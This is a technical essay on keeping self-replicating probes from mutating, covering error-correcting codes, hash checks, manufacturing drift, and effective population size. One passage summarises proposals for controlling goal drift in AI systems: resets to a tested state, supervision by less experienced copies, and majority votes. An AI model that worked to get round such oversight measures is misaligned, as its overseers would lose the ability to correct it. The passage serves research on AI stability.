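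Engineers can also nest one code inside another. In the spacecraft standard, the receiver decodes an inner code first, and the Reed–Solomon code then corrects the bursts of errors that remain. Ellery and Eiben point out that further layers could bring the error rate as low as desired, but would need more memory. In a 2024 paper, Ellery suggests giving extra layers to critical instructions, such as the number of offspring a probe should make.

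### Errors in the correcting machinery

The circuits that compare and repair data can fail too. Von Neumann addressed this in 1952 with a method that runs each step of a computation on several devices. Several voting devices then each pass the most common output to the next step, so a faulty voting device spoils only one of that step's inputs, and the next vote can remove the error.

With this method, the error rate falls exponentially as engineers add hardware. Hardware has to grow only in proportion to log(w) to keep the overall chance of failure constant as the number of operations, w, increases. Finnveden and colleagues put the total number of operations at about w log(w), which they consider manageable even for enormous computations. They add that later schemes improve on this.

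The storage example shows how slow logarithmic growth is. Going from five copies to seven lowered the error rate by a factor of about 20 billion. If voting on computations worked equally well, a fleet carrying out 20 billion times as many operations would need only two more copies of each circuit. But the method requires components that are already fairly reliable and fail independently.

A faulty repair circuit does not by itself make a probe a mutator, because the fault is in the machine, not in the description, and disappears when the machine wears out. Before then, however, the fault could let an error into a daughter's description that weakens the daughter's own checks. Engineers could guard against this by testing each finished copy before it starts work.

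### Checking a copy before it starts

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, propose using a checksum as an activation key. If the checksum of a new machine's instructions is wrong, construction stops, or the machine marks itself for disposal or destroys itself.

A modern version could use a cryptographic hash, a function that turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, such as 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different string. A factory would calculate the hash of each new description and compare it with the correct value. With a 256-bit hash, the chance that a randomly corrupted description passes is 2^-256, or about 10^-77. Even if every copying in the example fleet went wrong for ten billion years, the expected number of undetected errors would be about 10^-56.

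The check also reduces how accurate the copier has to be, because a factory can throw away a bad copy and try again. If the copier makes one error per 10^15 bits, a copy of the whole 10^15-bit description has about a 37% chance of being perfect, so the factory needs 2.7 attempts on average. If the copier makes one error per 10^9 bits, the factory will practically never copy the whole description perfectly in a single attempt. But it could divide the description into a billion blocks of a million bits and give each block its own hash. About one block in a thousand would fail, and recopying those would add only 0.1% to the work. A mediocre copier with a good check could therefore produce nearly perfect copies if the original was intact.

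A parent whose description already contains an error could calculate the hash from the faulty version, and the daughter's description would then match and pass. To prevent this, the fleet would have to use the hash that engineers calculated at launch. This hash is only 256 bits long, so each probe could carry thousands of copies. Probes in neighbouring systems could also compare hashes by radio, which would take ten years across 10 light years but require hardly any data.

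The checking hardware could also fail, but this would do lasting harm only if the codes missed a copying error at the same time. Suppose the codes miss an error once in 10^11 copyings and the check fails once in a million. If the two failures are independent, they coincide once in 10^17 copyings, which is about a thousand times the number needed to fill the galaxy. Most of those errors would leave the check's own instructions intact, so the next factory in the line could still detect the error. An error that disabled the check would be worse, because all the descendants would inherit a description without that protection.

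Engineers could reduce this risk by making the design brittle, so that almost any change stops it from working. Freitas and Merkle recommend this, and explain that machines may suit it better than organisms do. Organisms tend to tolerate small changes because evolution reached every living design through a series of small changes that all worked. Human designers can go straight to a precise design that would stop working if it were changed slightly. Ellery and Eiben cite experiments with Avida, software in which simple programs copy themselves, as evidence that replication does not guarantee an ability to evolve. Some programs can replicate, but any mutation would stop them from doing so.

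Freitas and Merkle also suggest giving up some of the generality of von Neumann's design. His constructor builds whatever a description specifies, which is why it will build mutants. A machine that could make only a narrow range of products might replicate without being able to evolve. It is unclear how narrow a probe's range could be, since it would have to cope with asteroids its designers had never seen.

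Brittleness would help least with the errors that matter most to the drift barrier, small losses in the copier's accuracy. A probe with such an error would work almost as well as one without it, so only a check would stop it from replicating. The hash provides that check because it rejects every change to the description, whether or not the change affects how the probe works.

Error correction would also reject useful changes. Finnveden and colleagues point out that it preserves data but does not prevent a system from changing through learning. If probes passed on what they had learned, their descriptions could diverge without any copying errors. Ellery and Eiben would prevent this in their lunar machine by fixing the connection strengths in its neural networks before use. Less restrictively, each probe could learn but pass on only the original description, though the fleet would then have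 to relearn the same lessons in every star system.

### The targets that engineers have set

Published targets for self-replicating machines are much less ambitious than these calculations. Ellery and Eiben were designing for the Moon and a limit of a million machines. They put the typical error rate in spacecraft communications at one bit in a million, describe one in 10^9 as routinely achievable in space systems, and call one in 10^15 desirable.

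Even the desirable rate would leave about one new error in each copy of the example fleet's description, and the routine rate would leave about a million. Filling the galaxy takes 10^14 copyings, so to expect no more than one error in total, engineers would need a rate of about 10^-29 per bit, 14 orders of magnitude below the desirable rate.

The target is more reasonable for a small population of machines with short descriptions. If the lunar machine's description were 10^9 bits long, copying it for a million machines at one error per 10^15 bits would produce about one error in total.

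Ordinary storage devices have similar error rates. Manufacturers commonly rate hard disks at no more than one unrecoverable read error per 10^14 or 10^15 bits. The drive usually detects these errors even though it cannot correct them, so a computer with another copy of the data can repair them. A probe would pass on only the undetected errors, which is a further reason to add a hash.

The accuracy a fleet needs also depends on the number of copying generations. Ellery wrote in a 2024 paper that a probe lineage would have to copy accurately for only 23 generations to spread through the galaxy. That number fits a fleet in which each probe makes two copies and keeps working, because the fleet would triple every generation and 3^23 is about 10^11, roughly the number of stars in the galaxy. But crossing 50,000 light years in 23 hops would require hops of more than 2,000 light years. The example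 fleet, which makes 10-light-year hops, would need at least 5,000 generations.

A lineage that copies itself 5,000 times instead of 23 accumulates about 200 times as many errors, but this makes little difference to the engineering. In the voting example, two extra copies of each bit would reduce errors by far more than a factor of 200.

### Whether errors would be rare or absent

Ellery and Eiben recommend five copies of the instructions, modelled on the Space Shuttle's five computers, and several layers of codes. Even with these measures, they conclude that some evolutionary divergence appears inevitable in a growing population of self-replicating machines. They therefore add other safeguards, such as making the lunar machines depend on sodium and chlorine from Earth, so that people could stop replication by cutting off the supply. Relying on supplies from Earth would be impractical for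 a fleet spread across the galaxy.

Ellery has since taken a firmer position in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025). The paper states that layers of coding and a limit on the number of generations can prevent the mutations that would make probes diverge, and that this removes the build-up of errors that Kowald predicts. For the coding, it cites Ellery's 2019 paper with Eiben, which calls divergence inevitable.

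No finite code makes a copying error impossible, so a population that grew and copied itself forever would eventually have one. But a real fleet has a finite size and lifetime, and engineers can choose a code for which the expected number of errors over that lifetime is well below one. Errors can therefore be inevitable in the unlimited case and still be preventable in a particular fleet, if the assumptions behind the calculation hold.

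Limiting the number of generations is a weaker safeguard. It imitates the Hayflick limit, the number of times a normal human cell can divide. Each probe would carry a counter, and when the counter ran out, the lineage would stop replicating and its mutations would stop spreading. But Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the Fruitfulness of Self-Replicating Machines*, found that counting mechanisms are vulnerable to cancerous runaway. If an error broke a lineage's counter, that lineage would keep replicating after its neighbours had stopped, and selection would strongly favour it.

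The limit would also have to be high enough for the fleet to do its job. If units wear out every thousand years, a fleet meant to last for billions of years would need a limit in the millions, which would do little to contain a mutant lineage before it reached that limit.

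## The case that copies degrade despite error correction

Codes and hashes can keep a probe's blueprint intact, but the parent's machines can still introduce errors when they cut, weld and assemble the new probe's parts. If those machines are slightly inaccurate, the new probe's machines may be too. Freitas and Merkle cite the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, who calls this physical mutation. A mistake in building a robot arm could make that arm more likely to repeat the mistake in the arms it builds, even though the blueprint never changes. Freitas and Merkle also cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison with prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without changing DNA.

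Von Neumann's scheme leaves out small flaws that pass from a parent's machine tools to its daughter's, because its constructor either works or fails. If such flaws reduce survival or replication, they count towards the harmful error rate, U. A fleet could then have a high U even with no errors in its description.

### Kowald's error catastrophe

Kowald, who worked at Newcastle University's Institute for Ageing, took this idea from cell biology. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes. In the 1960s, biologists realised that faulty ribosomes could therefore make even faultier ones. In later mathematical models, the outcome depends on whether ribosomes are more accurate than a critical threshold. If they are less accurate, each generation is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins, which biologists call an error catastrophe. If they are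 more accurate, as they normally are in living cells, the error rate settles at a steady level.

Kowald argues that a probe's factory has the same problem, and models it with two equations:

S(n) = q^n

T(n) = k/(S(n) − S_d)

S(n) is how well a probe of generation n works, where 1 is perfect. Each copying multiplies S by q, which Kowald sets to 0.95, so each copy works 5% less well than its parent. Replication stops altogether at the level S_d, which he sets to 0.1. T(n) is the time a probe of generation n takes to replicate, and k sets the overall speed. Kowald uses a k of 425, which makes the first replication take 500 years. He assumes that stars are 5 light years apart and that each flight takes another 500 years.

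| Generation | Distance from home (light years) | How well the probe works | Years to replicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 95% | 500 |
| 10 | 50 | 60% | 850 |
| 20 | 100 | 36% | 1,600 |
| 30 | 150 | 21% | 3,700 |
| 40 | 200 | 13% | 15,000 |
| 44 | 220 | 10.5% | 91,000 |

The fleet covers its first 100 light years in 29,000 years and its next 100 in 114,000. It never gets beyond 225 light years, a distance it would reach in 45,000 years if copies were as good as their parents.

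The equations guarantee this collapse because any q below 1 eventually brings S down to S_d. Kowald calls this a toy model and accepts that a stable probe is possible in principle, but mainly argues that nobody would want to build one.

Kowald's argument assumes that in every civilisation individuals have finite lifespans and projects compete for finite resources. Kowald estimates that even members of a species that had abolished ageing would live only about 1,000 years on average, because of disease and accidents. Probes would take 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away even if copies never got worse. Engineers would therefore care most about nearby stars and want probes that replicate quickly.

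Replication is fastest at an intermediate accuracy. A very inaccurate factory cannot finish a probe, or takes a long time because its equipment works badly, while a very accurate one is slow because it rejects more parts and has to build more checking equipment. Kowald argues that this optimum lies below the threshold for stability, and that engineers would choose an accuracy between the optimum and the threshold. Their probes would get far enough to be useful, but would eventually fail.

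### Where the model is weak

Kowald argues that engineers with a barely stable design could always save time by accepting slightly worse parts, but does not calculate which design replicates fastest. The argument holds only if worse parts would still speed up replication at that point. If poor equipment already slows the factory down, the fastest design is a stable one.

The argument about motives works only if it applies to every civilisation. A single civilisation that wanted to settle the whole galaxy, or that cared about what happened after its members died, would have a reason to make its probes' copying stable.

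The 5% loss is also only an assumption. In Kowald's model, the number of generations before collapse is ln(S_d)/ln(q). With S_d at 0.1, a lineage could complete the 5,000 copyings from the galactic centre to the rim if it lost no more than about 0.046% of function per copying. If the lineage then had to replace worn-out units for a billion years, which would take a million copyings, the loss per copying would have to be below 0.00023%. A slowly deteriorating design could therefore fill the galaxy and still fail later.

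In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery (2022) treats Kowald's argument as one about accumulating mutations, which error-correcting codes can prevent. This does not answer Kowald, because the probes in his argument deteriorate even when their software is intact. In the 2025 paper on technosignatures, Ellery adds that precision measurement and calibration could keep manufacturing accurate over many generations. That does address the problem, but the paper gives it only one sentence and does not model how errors would behave.

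Ashworth (2022), in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, disputes the claim that probes must fail after some number of generations. Ashworth considers growth rates, propulsion, the size of the first settlement's economy and the motives of builders and machines, and concludes that probes could spread across the galaxy if initial conditions were favourable. Ellery cites the paper for the point that expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail.

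Launching more probes makes up for failures if the failures are independent. If every factory launches two probes and a third of them fail at random, the fleet still grows by a third each generation. But in Kowald's model all lineages decline together, so launching more probes does not help. Extra launches would help if daughters varied in quality and factories launched only the best ones, or if natural selection favoured the better-built lines. However, neither kind of selection can stop the decline unless some daughters are at least as good as their parents.

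### Whether flaws fade or grow

A simple equation shows what separates a stable fleet from a deteriorating one. Suppose a machine tool's guide rail is out of line by an amount e. Its daughter's rail inherits a share a of that misalignment, and the copying process adds a new misalignment b:

e(next) = a × e + b

Suppose each copy inherits its parent's misalignment multiplied by a, and each copying adds a new flaw of size b, here 0.001 mm. If a is less than 1, old flaws shrink with each copying and the misalignment levels off at b/(1 − a), which is 0.002 mm when a is 0.5. If a is exactly 1, flaws accumulate, reaching 5 mm after 5,000 copyings if they are all in the same direction, or typically about 0.07 mm if their directions are random. If a is 1.05, each copying enlarges the old flaws, and the misalignment reaches 2.6 mm after only 100 copyings.

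Better machining reduces b, but the long-term outcome depends on a, which also affects natural selection. Suppose an error in the description makes factories build slightly less accurately. If the resulting flaws halve with each copying, their total effect equals about two generations at full strength, so the persistence time in Lynch's formula is about 2, as in sexual organisms. For flaws that cost 1% of offspring, selection against the less accurate factories would be a fiftieth as strong as if the flaws were permanent, so drift could overwhelm it more easily.

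Human history shows that *a* can be less than 1. In *What the Comments Taught Me*, Randy Chung, a reader commenting on Marinko (2026), points out that people started with stones and bones and eventually built machines that make more accurate machines. Marinko, a metallurgist, replies that each step relied on existing knowledge and infrastructure, and on a planet with concentrated ores, water and air. Marinko doesn't rule out a probe making similar progress, but says nobody has worked out what resources it would take.

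Some of that improvement comes from geometry. Two metal plates ground against each other can fit together perfectly even if one bulges and the other is hollow. But if each of three plates fits both of the others, all three must be flat. Machinists have used this method since the nineteenth century to make accurate surfaces from inaccurate ones.

### Checking a factory with its own instruments

Quality control can miss bad parts because the factory also builds the instruments that measure them. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), an article on self-replicating machines, gives the example of a probe whose length sensor reads 1% high. If the probe uses that sensor to calibrate its daughter's, the daughter inherits the error and accepts parts that are the wrong size. A second sensor does not help if the factory calibrates it against the first.

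The problem extends to materials. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, points out that making a heat-resistant furnace lining requires a furnace, and that repair systems age along with everything else. The Voyager spacecraft have lasted roughly 50 years, and engineers have no experience of machines working for much longer, while a slow interstellar flight could take tens of thousands of years.

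A stored reference can break the circle if it is digital. A probe can check its description against the hash from launch, and the two either match exactly or don't, so even small differences are detected. A physical reference, such as a metal block of known length, is less reliable because it can change. Until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. Over about a century, the masses of the cylinder and its official copies drifted apart by around 50 micrograms, and nobody could tell for certain which had changed.

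A fleet would also run out of reference instruments that it could not make. Marinko notes that a 1980 NASA study estimated a self-replicating factory would make only about 90–96% of its own components, and that the missing parts are the hardest to make, including sensors and precision bearings. If a fleet left home with 1,000 reference instruments and each factory needed one, it could equip only 1,000 factories.

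Physical constants do not have these problems. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* proposes calibrating each generation against atomic spectral lines, the spacing of atoms in crystals and the speed of light. For example, an interferometer can measure distance by counting waves of 633-nanometre light from neon atoms, which emit the same light around every star. Moving a mirror in the interferometer by 1 mm makes the combined light brighten and dim about 3,160 times, so a length sensor that read 1% high would disagree with the count by about 32 cycles.

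The parent still builds the interferometer, so some of the parent's inaccuracy can pass to the copy. If the mirror moved at an angle of one degree to the beam, the measured distance would be about 0.015% too short. But this error is much smaller than the misalignment that caused it, which keeps a below 1. A second instrument that relied on a different constant could reveal larger faults.

Constants only help with properties that a factory measures. A bearing can have exactly the right dimensions and still wear out in half the expected time because of an impurity the factory doesn't test for. If the new factory's equipment contaminates its own bearings in the same way, the flaw is heritable and goes undetected. A fleet is stable only if a is below 1 for every property that matters, including ones its engineers did not think to test.

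The article also estimates how accurate manufacturing must be, using a formula that the chemist Manfred Eigen published in 1971 for self-copying molecules. By this formula, a probe with a million specifications must have an error rate below one in a million per copying. But molecules in Eigen's theory copy their errors directly, whereas a factory builds each new part from the description. An out-of-tolerance part is comparable to a molecular copying error only if it causes the same fault in the next generation. The article links Eigen's formula to Kowald, but Kowald's model comes from the separate work on ribosomes.

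### Faults that affect every copy at once

Error-correcting codes have a similar weakness when the copies they compare can fail together, which engineers call common-mode failure. Seven memory chips from the same contaminated batch of silicon might all lose data early, or a burst of radiation could hit them all at once.

In the earlier voting example, seven copies of each bit gave about 6 × 10^-22 expected errors per unit in a thousand years. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-billion chance per copying that a shared fault corrupts the description and gets past the checks:

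chance of corruption ≈ 10^-9 + 6 × 10^-22 ≈ 10^-9

Over the 10^14 copyings that fill the example fleet's systems, the shared fault would corrupt about 100,000 descriptions, compared with about 6 × 10^-8 from voting failures alone. Using nine or even ninety copies would not reduce the corruption from the shared fault.

Engineers would need to keep the chance of a shared fault below 10^-14 per copying to expect fewer than one corrupted description. They would have to rely on their understanding of the design rather than on testing, because showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 × 10^14 copyings without a failure, three times as many as it takes to fill the galaxy.

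Error correction has failed in real hardware. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* describes a 2005 analysis by Sterpone and Violante of reprogrammable chips that ran three copies of a circuit and took a majority vote. Up to 13% of radiation-induced bit flips could get past the vote because they struck the memory that set the chip's wiring.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping copies in many distant places and replacing any that a disaster destroys. They add that large faults are usually noticeable, because they have a visible cause or stop the system from working. A settled system with 1,000 units could follow this advice, but a founding probe in flight has all its copies in one spacecraft. If radiation destroys that spacecraft, the fleet loses a probe but does not inherit an error. Only faults that escape a probe's checks and leave it able to replicate raise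 U.

Distance does not protect probes against a design fault, since they all have the same design. If a clock counter overflowed after 10,000 years and shut down the factory, every factory would stop at the same age. Selection could not remove the fault, because every lineage would have it. One remedy is to use different designs for the same job. The Space Shuttle's fifth computer, for example, ran separately written software, so a bug in the other four would not necessarily affect it. A probe could use the same approach for its checks, but it would need a longer description and have to build more kinds of parts.

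### Changes that pass every check

A probe can also change without any fault. Finnveden and colleagues accept that error correction does not prevent changes that come from processing new data correctly. They discuss AI systems, which have to learn about the world to act in it. If a system's goals are closely connected to the rest of its thinking, as people's seem to be, new information could change them. The concepts that define a goal could also change in meaning as the system learns.

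They suggest safeguards such as regularly resetting systems to a tested state, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and taking a majority vote among copies with different histories. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate unwanted drift. But they acknowledge that constantly resetting every system would stop it from acting competently, and that some situations are too long or complex to simulate in a test.

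Probes face the same trade-off. In a 2022 paper, Ellery says that probes must be able to learn or evolve to adapt to unfamiliar star systems, but also suggests storing their neural networks in read-only form to prevent learning. Robots with fixed networks, like those Ellery and Eiben propose, might cope on the Moon, which engineers can study in advance, but would be more likely to struggle at an unfamiliar asteroid.

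Resetting each daughter to the original description would stop it from inheriting what its parent had learned, but that learning could still affect how the daughter was built. Suppose a factory in a system with poor ore learns to accept looser tolerances because it would otherwise produce nothing. Its daughter would start with the original software but less precise machines. If those machines could not meet the original tolerances either, the daughter might also learn to accept looser ones, even in a system with good ore.

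Ellery's 2022 paper also suggests broadcasting new designs to probes already in space. An authorized update that contained a flaw would then be a common-mode fault, affecting every probe that installed it. Error correction would preserve the flaw because the update would have a valid hash.

A wider dispute is whether success at correcting bits is good evidence that a whole factory can be kept stable. A computer can detect errors in stored data without knowing what the data mean, because any difference from the original is an error. A factory, however, has to differ from its parent in some ways, because it uses different ore in a different place. Someone has to decide which differences are harmful, and a harmful one may appear only when several individually acceptable parts work together. Sceptics therefore argue that each level above the stored data needs its own definition of an error and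 its own way to correct it.

Testing at several levels can achieve much of this. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* describes a 1997 proposal by Ralph Merkle to assemble machines in stages and test the modules at each stage. Merkle calculated that this could tolerate module failure rates of 0.1% or more. At a rate of 0.1%, an untested machine with 1,000 modules would have only a 37% chance of containing no faulty ones. With reliable tests, the factory would typically replace about one module per machine. The method depends on the tests detecting the faults that matter. It is easier to detect a motor that does not turn than a factory whose tests have begun to pass slightly worse motors.

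## Effective population size when each settlement starts from one probe

The drift barrier depends on the effective population size, Ne, which the calculations so far have assumed. The example fleet has 1,000 replicating units in each of 10^11 star systems. If nothing passed between systems, selection would act within separate populations, each with an Ne of about 1,000. If all the units competed as one population, Ne could be as high as 10^14. With antimutators that remove a tenth of errors, the barrier is at a U of 10^-2 when Ne is 1,000 and 10^-13 when Ne is 10^14. A fleet's place in that range depends mainly on how often probes travel to systems that are already settled and whether they can compete there.

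### What subdivision does by itself

Sewall Wright's island model is the usual starting point. It has n local populations of fixed size N, and in each generation migrants from the other populations replace a fraction m of each one's members. In the fleet, a migrant would be a probe that lands in a settled system and takes the place of a local unit. Wright measured how far the populations have diverged with FST, roughly the share of all genetic variation that lies between populations and not within them. It is 0 if they are thoroughly mixed and 1 if each is uniform inside but different from the rest. The effective size of the whole is:

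Ne = nN/(1 − FST)

Subdivision raises Ne. Suppose each system in the example fleet receives one migrant every 1,000 generations, or every million years if each unit lasts a thousand years. For units with one parent, FST is about 1/(1 + 2Nm), or 0.998, and Ne is 5 × 10^16, which is 500 times the number of units in existence.

Charlesworth, Charlesworth and Barton (2003) explain this in *The Effects of Genetic and Geographic Structure on Neutral Variation* by tracing ancestry backwards. Two lineages can meet in a common ancestor only when both are in the same place, and if migration is rare, this takes a very long time. Meanwhile, different variants survive in different systems, where almost nothing displaces them. With no migration, the formula gives an infinite Ne.

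The larger Ne does not make selection more powerful. *A diffusion approximation for selection and drift in a subdivided population* (Cherry and Wakeley, 2003) showed that an island population behaves like a well-mixed one that is larger but has weaker selection, and that the two changes cancel exactly. Selection can act only where better and worse variants share a system. When FST is 0.998, only 0.2% of the variation is inside systems, so selection is 500 times weaker while Ne is 500 times larger. The ceiling for the drift barrier is therefore still 10^14.

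The geneticist Takeo Maruyama had reached a matching result in 1970, as Abbara and Bitbol (2023) recount in *Frequent asymmetric migrations suppress natural selection in spatially structured populations*. He found that subdivision does not affect a variant's chance of taking over, as long as migration leaves the variant's overall share of the population unchanged. An antimutator with a 0.1% advantage would have about a 0.2% chance of taking over, whether the fleet was one well-mixed population or 10^11 systems that exchanged probes evenly.

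Waples considers the assumptions behind Wright's large Ne unrealistic, because they give local populations a fixed size, so that none ever dies out. A fleet might fit those assumptions better than any species does. Engineers could program every system to maintain 1,000 units and send its neighbours as many probes as it accepts from them, though they could not stop a star from destroying the factories around it.

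### Hubs and one-way traffic

In a more general model, Whitlock and Barton (1997), in *The effective size of a subdivided population*, allow some populations to contribute more than others to later generations. If all the populations are the same size, their formula becomes:

Ne = nN/[(1 + var υ)(1 − FST)]

Here υ is a population's eventual contribution to the ancestry of the whole, scaled to average 1, and var υ is its variance. If all populations contribute equally, the variance is zero and the formula reduces to Wright's.

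If only one system in a thousand leaves descendants in the long run, each of those systems has a υ of 1,000 and the rest have a υ of 0, so 1 + var υ is 1,000. If the successful systems mix freely, Ne is 10^11. In the extreme case, one hub supplies replacements for every other system and accepts none. Then 1 + var υ is 10^11, and Ne is the hub's own 1,000 units, no matter how many more systems are added.

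Whitlock and Barton conclude that subdivision usually makes Ne smaller than it would be in a single mixed population living on the same resources. If one hub system supplied machines to the others, a mutator that took over the hub by chance would eventually reach the entire fleet. Designers might still want a hub, because one well-equipped system could supply better machines than its neighbours could build.

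Uneven traffic also weakens selection in less extreme cases. Abbara and Bitbol modelled local populations that repeatedly grow, exchange members and shrink back to a fixed size. They proved that, when migration is frequent, selection keeps its full strength only if every population sends out as many migrants as it receives. They also studied a star-shaped network, with one central population linked to several outer ones. When the flow into the centre along each link is a quarter of the flow out, a new variant is four times as likely to take over if it arises in the centre than if it arises in an outer population. Most variants arise in the outer populations, so the average chance is lower than in a mixed population. Their simulations, with five populations of about 1,000 and a million runs per case, agreed with the theory.

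A similar effect appears in *Hydrodynamic flow in the gut hinders the fixation of beneficial mutants* (2026), a model of bacteria carried by a one-way current. *Effects of Periodic Migration on Selection in Subdivided Populations* (2026) found that selection was weaker when populations exchanged migrants at different times than when they did so at the same time. Launches between moving stars would probably also happen at different times.

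However, Abbara and Bitbol found that a star network can strengthen selection when migration is rare, advantages are very small and the centre receives more migrants than it sends out. In their five populations, migration was rare if its probability was below about 10^-6 per step, which is close to the rate assumed above for the fleet. A hub that took in probes from many systems, let them compete and sent few back might therefore help keep copying accurate.

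### Systems that die out and start again

A flare or a shared fault could destroy every unit in a system, and a neighbour might then resettle it with a single probe. Slatkin (1977), in *Gene Flow and Genetic Drift in a Species Subject to Frequent Local Extinctions*, pointed out that resettlement after a local extinction adds another round of chance, much like drift, because only a few founders are chosen. The founders also carry variants from one place to another. The size of both effects depends on where the founders come from. Slatkin found that chance played a much larger part when founders came from a single population, as a lone probe must, than when they were drawn at random from all populations.

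Barton (1993), in *The probability of fixation of a favoured allele in a subdivided population*, calculated how this affects selection. When a migrant arrives in a settled system, its descendants have to compete with the local units, and a better variant is slightly more likely to win, but a founder's variant takes over an empty system without competition. The more often systems die out relative to how often they receive migrants, the more a variant's spread depends on luck.

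Let x be the chance per generation that a system dies out and a single probe resettles it. For weak selection, Barton's result is equivalent to replacing the census size with:

effective size for selection = nN × m/(m + x) × 1/(1 + N × x)

Neutral variants, which don't affect survival or replication, need a different formula for Ne. Two lines of descent enter the same system at a rate of about 2(m + x)/n per generation, and once there they share an ancestor with probability FST. The neutral Ne is therefore about n/[2(m + x)FST]. The table applies both formulas to the example fleet.

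| Migrants reaching each settled system | How often a system dies out | Ne for neutral variants | Effective size for selection | Barrier if an antimutator removes a tenth of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 generations | never | 5 × 10^16 | 10^14 | U = 10^-13 |
| 1 per 1,000 generations | once in 10,000 generations | 5 × 10^14 | 9 × 10^11 | U = 10^-11 |
| 1 per 1,000 generations | once in 100 generations | 5 × 10^12 | 9 × 10^8 | U = 10^-8 |
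| 1 per million generations | once in 10,000 generations | 5 × 10^14 | 9 × 10^8 | U = 10^-8 |

Barton warns that neutral variants are a poor guide to how selected ones will fare. If the fleet's systems die out once in 10,000 generations and receive a migrant every 1,000, neutral variants suggest an Ne five times the census, but selection is only as effective as it would be in a mixed population with less than 1% of the fleet's units. *Selection in a Subdivided Population With Local Extinction and Recolonization* reaches the compatible conclusion that a population subdivided in this way is equivalent to an undivided one with both a different size and a different strength of selection.

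System extinction reduces a variant's chance of taking over the fleet less when the variant has a large advantage. With the same migration and extinction rates, an antimutator with a 1% advantage would be about six times less likely to take over than in a fleet whose systems never died out, and one with an advantage far below 0.1% would be about 110 times less likely. This particularly hinders improvements in copying accuracy, because an antimutator's advantage shrinks as copying improves.

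Sending more founders would help. Barton found that if they come from many populations, extinction can never reduce a favourable variant's chance by more than half, because the founders compete while the new population is growing. A fleet could copy this by sending probes from several systems to each empty one, though this would take more launches. These results also assume that systems with better factories are no more likely than others to send out founders, so they leave out selection between settlements.

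### Why the local figure may matter most

The fleet-wide sizes in the table apply to a population whose lines of descent have had time to mix. With one migrant per system every million years, mixing would take far longer than the age of the universe.

A newcomer with a neutral variant has a 1 in 1,000 chance that its descendants will eventually replace the 1,000 local lines. If one newcomer arrives every million years, outsiders would take over a given system about once in a billion years. An advantage well below 0.1% would hardly change that rate. Drift and selection within a system take only about 1,000 generations, or a million years. The fleet would therefore behave much like 10^11 separate populations for its first billion years, each with an Ne of about 1,000. Selection for accuracy would stall at a U of around 10^-2 in most of them, even though the long-term barrier would be many orders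 of magnitude lower.

The local Ne can also differ from 1,000. It is roughly N/V, where V is the variance in how many replacements each unit builds. V is about 1 if each replacement has a randomly chosen parent. If ten master factories built all 1,000 units in each generation, V would be 99 and Ne would be about 10. Engineers might instead have every unit build exactly one replacement, which would make V zero and eliminate drift. This would also eliminate selection, because a line with a faulty copier would survive as long as it could still build a replacement.

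### Chains of single founders

A probe's description has passed through a long series of founders on the way to its present system. The Ne of a line that repeatedly grows and shrinks is the harmonic mean of its sizes, which the smallest sizes dominate. If a founder's descendants double ten times and then launch the next founder, the population sizes before each doubling are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and their harmonic mean is about 5. Waiting another 1,000 generations at the full size of 1,024 before launching would raise Ne only to about 340.

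The closest living comparison is a mutation-accumulation line. Krasovec, Rickaby and Filatov (2020), in *Evolution of Mutation Rate in Astronomically Large Phytoplankton Populations*, kept 15 such lines of a single-celled alga for eight months, restarting each from one cell every two weeks. They estimated an average effective population size of 7.6, although each line grew to thousands of cells between transfers.

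With an Ne of 5, errors that reduce the number of offspring by much less than a fifth would build up almost as if selection did not exist. Selection can still act on errors with larger effects. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Prochlorococcus have low global mutation rate and small effective population size*, ran the same kind of experiment on an ocean bacterium. Of the 170 single-letter mutations they found, 79 were in one gene, and cells with mutations there survived better on the laboratory plates, so selection had evidently acted between transfers. In a chain of probes, selection would also remove disabling errors, because a probe that cannot build a factory cannot start a settlement, but it would not remove errors that make copying only slightly less accurate.

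The harm from weak selection depends on the designed error rate. A chain of 5,000 copyings would collect about 50 harmful errors if U were 10^-2. If U were 10^-12, only about one such chain in 200 million would collect any, so weak selection would make almost no difference.

### Vast populations with modest effective sizes

*Prochlorococcus*, the bacterium that Chen and colleagues studied, is the most abundant photosynthetic organism on Earth, with about 3 × 10^27 cells. Biologists had generally assumed that its Ne was enormous. Bobay and Ochman (2017), in *The Evolution of Bacterial Genome Architecture*, cite an estimate of 1.5 × 10^9 and suggest, based on the census population, that Ne could be as high as 10^13.

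Chen and colleagues measured the mutation rate directly. They started 150 lines from one cell and maintained them for 1,065 days, and 141 survived. They used only the 41 lines in which the gene under selection had not mutated, to avoid distortion from that gene. These lines had 30 mutations, which gives a rate of 3.5 × 10^-10 per site per generation. They estimated an effective population size (Ne) of 1.68 × 10^7 by combining this rate with genetic diversity in the wild.

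The census of 3 × 10^27 covers many separate populations, so it should not be compared directly with that estimate. Among 418 genomes from the group they studied, the researchers identified 255 genetically isolated populations, though they suspect that incomplete genomes inflated the count. Earlier researchers had estimated that one such population contains around 10^13 cells, which is still about 600,000 times Ne. The estimated Ne also depends on where biologists draw the boundaries of a population, and it rose when Chen and colleagues included more distant relatives.

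Abundance does not even predict which bacteria have the larger Ne. Zhang, Hellweger and Luo (2024) report in *Genome reduction occurred in early Prochlorococcus with an unusually low effective population size* that several other marine bacteria have an Ne about ten times higher than that of *Prochlorococcus*. They also used simulations to argue that the ancestors of *Prochlorococcus* went through a severe bottleneck, with an Ne of 100,000 or less, when ice covered much of the planet hundreds of millions of years ago. That bottleneck is too old to explain today's low Ne, so something more recent must be keeping it low. An Ne based on genetic diversity reflects roughly the last 2Ne generations, which for *Prochlorococcus* is less than 100,000 years at its laboratory growth rate.

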